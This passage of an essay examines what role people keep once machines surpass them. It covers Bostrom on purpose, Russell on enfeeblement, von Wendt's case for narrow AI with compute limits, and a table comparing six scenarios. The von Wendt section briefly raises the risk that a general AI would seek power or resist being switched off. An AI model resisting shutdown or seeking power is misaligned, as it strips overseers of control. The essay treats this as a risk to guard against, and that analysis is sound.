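In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes that machines do everything better than people and that everyone shares in the wealth, and asks what people would then live for. If machines took only the paid work, people could still fill their days with things that need effort, such as raising children, keeping fit and learning. Bostrom also considers a deeper redundancy, in which these efforts lose their practical point too. A drug might keep people fit without exercise, and a change to the brain might give them knowledge without study. The planner's ability to work across fields would be a personal accomplishment, like playing the cello.

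Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things that are worthwhile for their own sake. They could also set goals that no machine could achieve for them. A golfer who wants to get round the course by her own skill gains nothing if a robot carries the ball to the hole. Other purposes come from ties between people. Someone who has promised a dying friend to look after his garden may not be keeping the promise if she leaves it all to a machine.

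Correspondence chess gives this some support, since people still put years into it although computers play better. But those players have other purposes in their lives, and a hobby may not replace the feeling of being needed. A planner who designs imaginary towns for pleasure knows that nobody will drown if she gets the drains wrong. One could answer that her neighbours shouldn't have to live in danger so that she can feel useful. That is a good reason to let the machine build the wall, but it doesn't restore her feeling of being needed.

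The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more worried about what people would forget. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that about 100 billion people have spent a total of around a trillion years, or roughly ten years each, learning what their civilisation knew and teaching it to others. They had to, because the knowledge would otherwise have been lost. Once machines can both store and use knowledge, people have much less reason to make the effort. Russell calls the result enfeeblement. He mentions E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine for everything and no longer understand it when it begins to fail.

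This could happen without hostile machines or greedy owners. The studies of doctors and students who used AI show how skill might weaken in individuals, and Russell extends the worry to a whole civilisation over generations. He thinks the remedy would have to be cultural rather than technical, with people coming to value ability and independence for their own sake. A society could also deliberately preserve some skills. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, in case attackers disabled satellite navigation. But nobody has a list of what it takes to judge a flood plan, the way a navy can list the skills it would need in an emergency. People might also stop seeing the point of such lessons after a century without an emergency.

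People's comfort would also need protecting. Russell and Bostrom both describe people who depend on machines, or on the owners of machines, to keep providing for them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because institutions need people, this provision would have to rely on good will, good law or the design of the machines.

### People choose to build only narrow AI

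Karl von Wendt would avoid all this by not building general machines. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he argues that nobody knows how to make sure a self-improving AGI would pursue good goals, and that developers should concentrate on narrow systems at least until someone can prove they have solved this. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without a model of the world that includes itself, so he sees no reason for it to seek power or resist being switched off. He expects narrow systems to bring benefits such as cures for most diseases and automated factories. People would still choose the problems, exercise general judgement and apply the results.

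Only this account proposes to make the human-generalist view true through policy, and it relies more on human specialists than that view usually does. *Keep The Future Human*, a longer case for the same policy, says that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because we already have human ones, and that AI should give such experts powerful tools. The city on the tidal river would still have a hydrologist, with a much better flood model, and the planner could ask him what the model leaves out.

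Von Wendt accepts that a network of narrow systems could never do everything an AGI could do, and that building so many separate systems might be harder and more expensive. He also admits that narrow systems working together could form something like an AGI. A reader's comment on the essay unintentionally shows how easily this might happen. The reader compares AGI to stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell but are especially likely to turn cancerous. An adult body has more than 30 trillion cells and keeps only about 200,000 as stem cells, with nearly all the rest committed to a narrow job. But those narrow cells together make up a person, who is general enough to plan a city's flood defences, so a rule based only on what each part can do would miss what the parts can do together.

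Competition is a bigger threat to the proposal. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human oversight to fall behind those that don't, and a company that sold only narrow tools could lose customers to one that sold a single system for everything. Each developer might prefer a world without AGI and still build it for fear that a rival would. It is also late for a purely voluntary choice. Von Wendt wrote his essay after the 2023 open letter, which he signed, calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. The leading models are now broad enough that his policy would mean giving up products people already use, or at least stopping their development.

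A government could change the incentives by making AGI illegal, but it would have to enforce the ban. If a developer expected to gain $10 billion by breaking it and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter a developer who cared only about money. A single country's ban would also do little about developers elsewhere. *Keep The Future Human* relies partly on limits on computation, since many of the best narrow systems need far less computation than general models do. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so these limits are easier to check than a rule about what an AI understands.

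The limit would have to keep tightening, though. If the computation needed for AGI fell as fast as Epoch AI's figure for the cost of AI performance, about 13-fold a year, a limit set at a hundredth of what AGI requires now would stop working in less than two years. It would probably last longer than that, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, and running a model is different from training one.

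Von Wendt could reply that governments' imperfect controls on other dangerous technologies have still prevented a great deal of harm. Even a delay would be useful if researchers used it to make general systems safe. But the arrangement that had left general judgement to people would end when the delay did.

### Does it matter who is the better generalist?

Only the last of the six accounts plainly fails if machines become better than people at combining knowledge from different fields, and two of the others assume that they will.

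| Account | Would it fail if machines became better at combining fields? | What people's position would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Only if people have to earn control through better results | Results, or laws that keep people in charge |
| People are valued for their differences | No | Thinking differently from machines, and not too far behind them |
| People merge with machines | No, though merged people would have to keep up | Links between brain and computer, and who runs them |
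| People lose influence | No, it assumes that machines take over most roles | Whatever ownership and political rights people manage to keep |
| People are provided for | No, it assumes that machines do everything better | The continued willingness of owners, governments or machines to provide |
| People build only narrow AI | Yes | A limit that developers obey |

The fourth premise of the human-generalist view is that people's advantage in ability would secure them a role, and history gives plenty of reason to doubt it. In ancient Rome, enslaved people worked as doctors, teachers and accountants, and some were far better educated than the families who owned them. Their ability made them valuable, but the law gave most of that value to their owners. A planner who was better than any machine at fitting a flood plan together could likewise find that a company owned her work or that the council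 had stopped listening to planners. Even if she were indispensable, she could find no purpose in her work if she spent her days approving plans for people she never met.

People also have power, income and purpose without being the best at anything, so they would not automatically lose these if machines surpassed them at every kind of thinking. A resident who can't read a flood map has the same vote as the planner. A pensioner who owns shares receives dividends whether or not she could run the company, and parents don't usually stop caring for a child because a nurse would do it better.

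But losing the lead could weaken these protections over time. People can win and defend rights more easily when others need something from them, so it would be safer to settle who owns the machines, and who can overrule them, while human work still matters. People would also have to understand enough to use the rights they kept. A council that can lawfully reject a flood plan has little real power if nobody in the city can tell a bad plan from a good one. The councillors need enough knowledge to ask what the plan would do to the poorer districts and to recognise when the answer doesn't make sense, even if the machine is better at planning.
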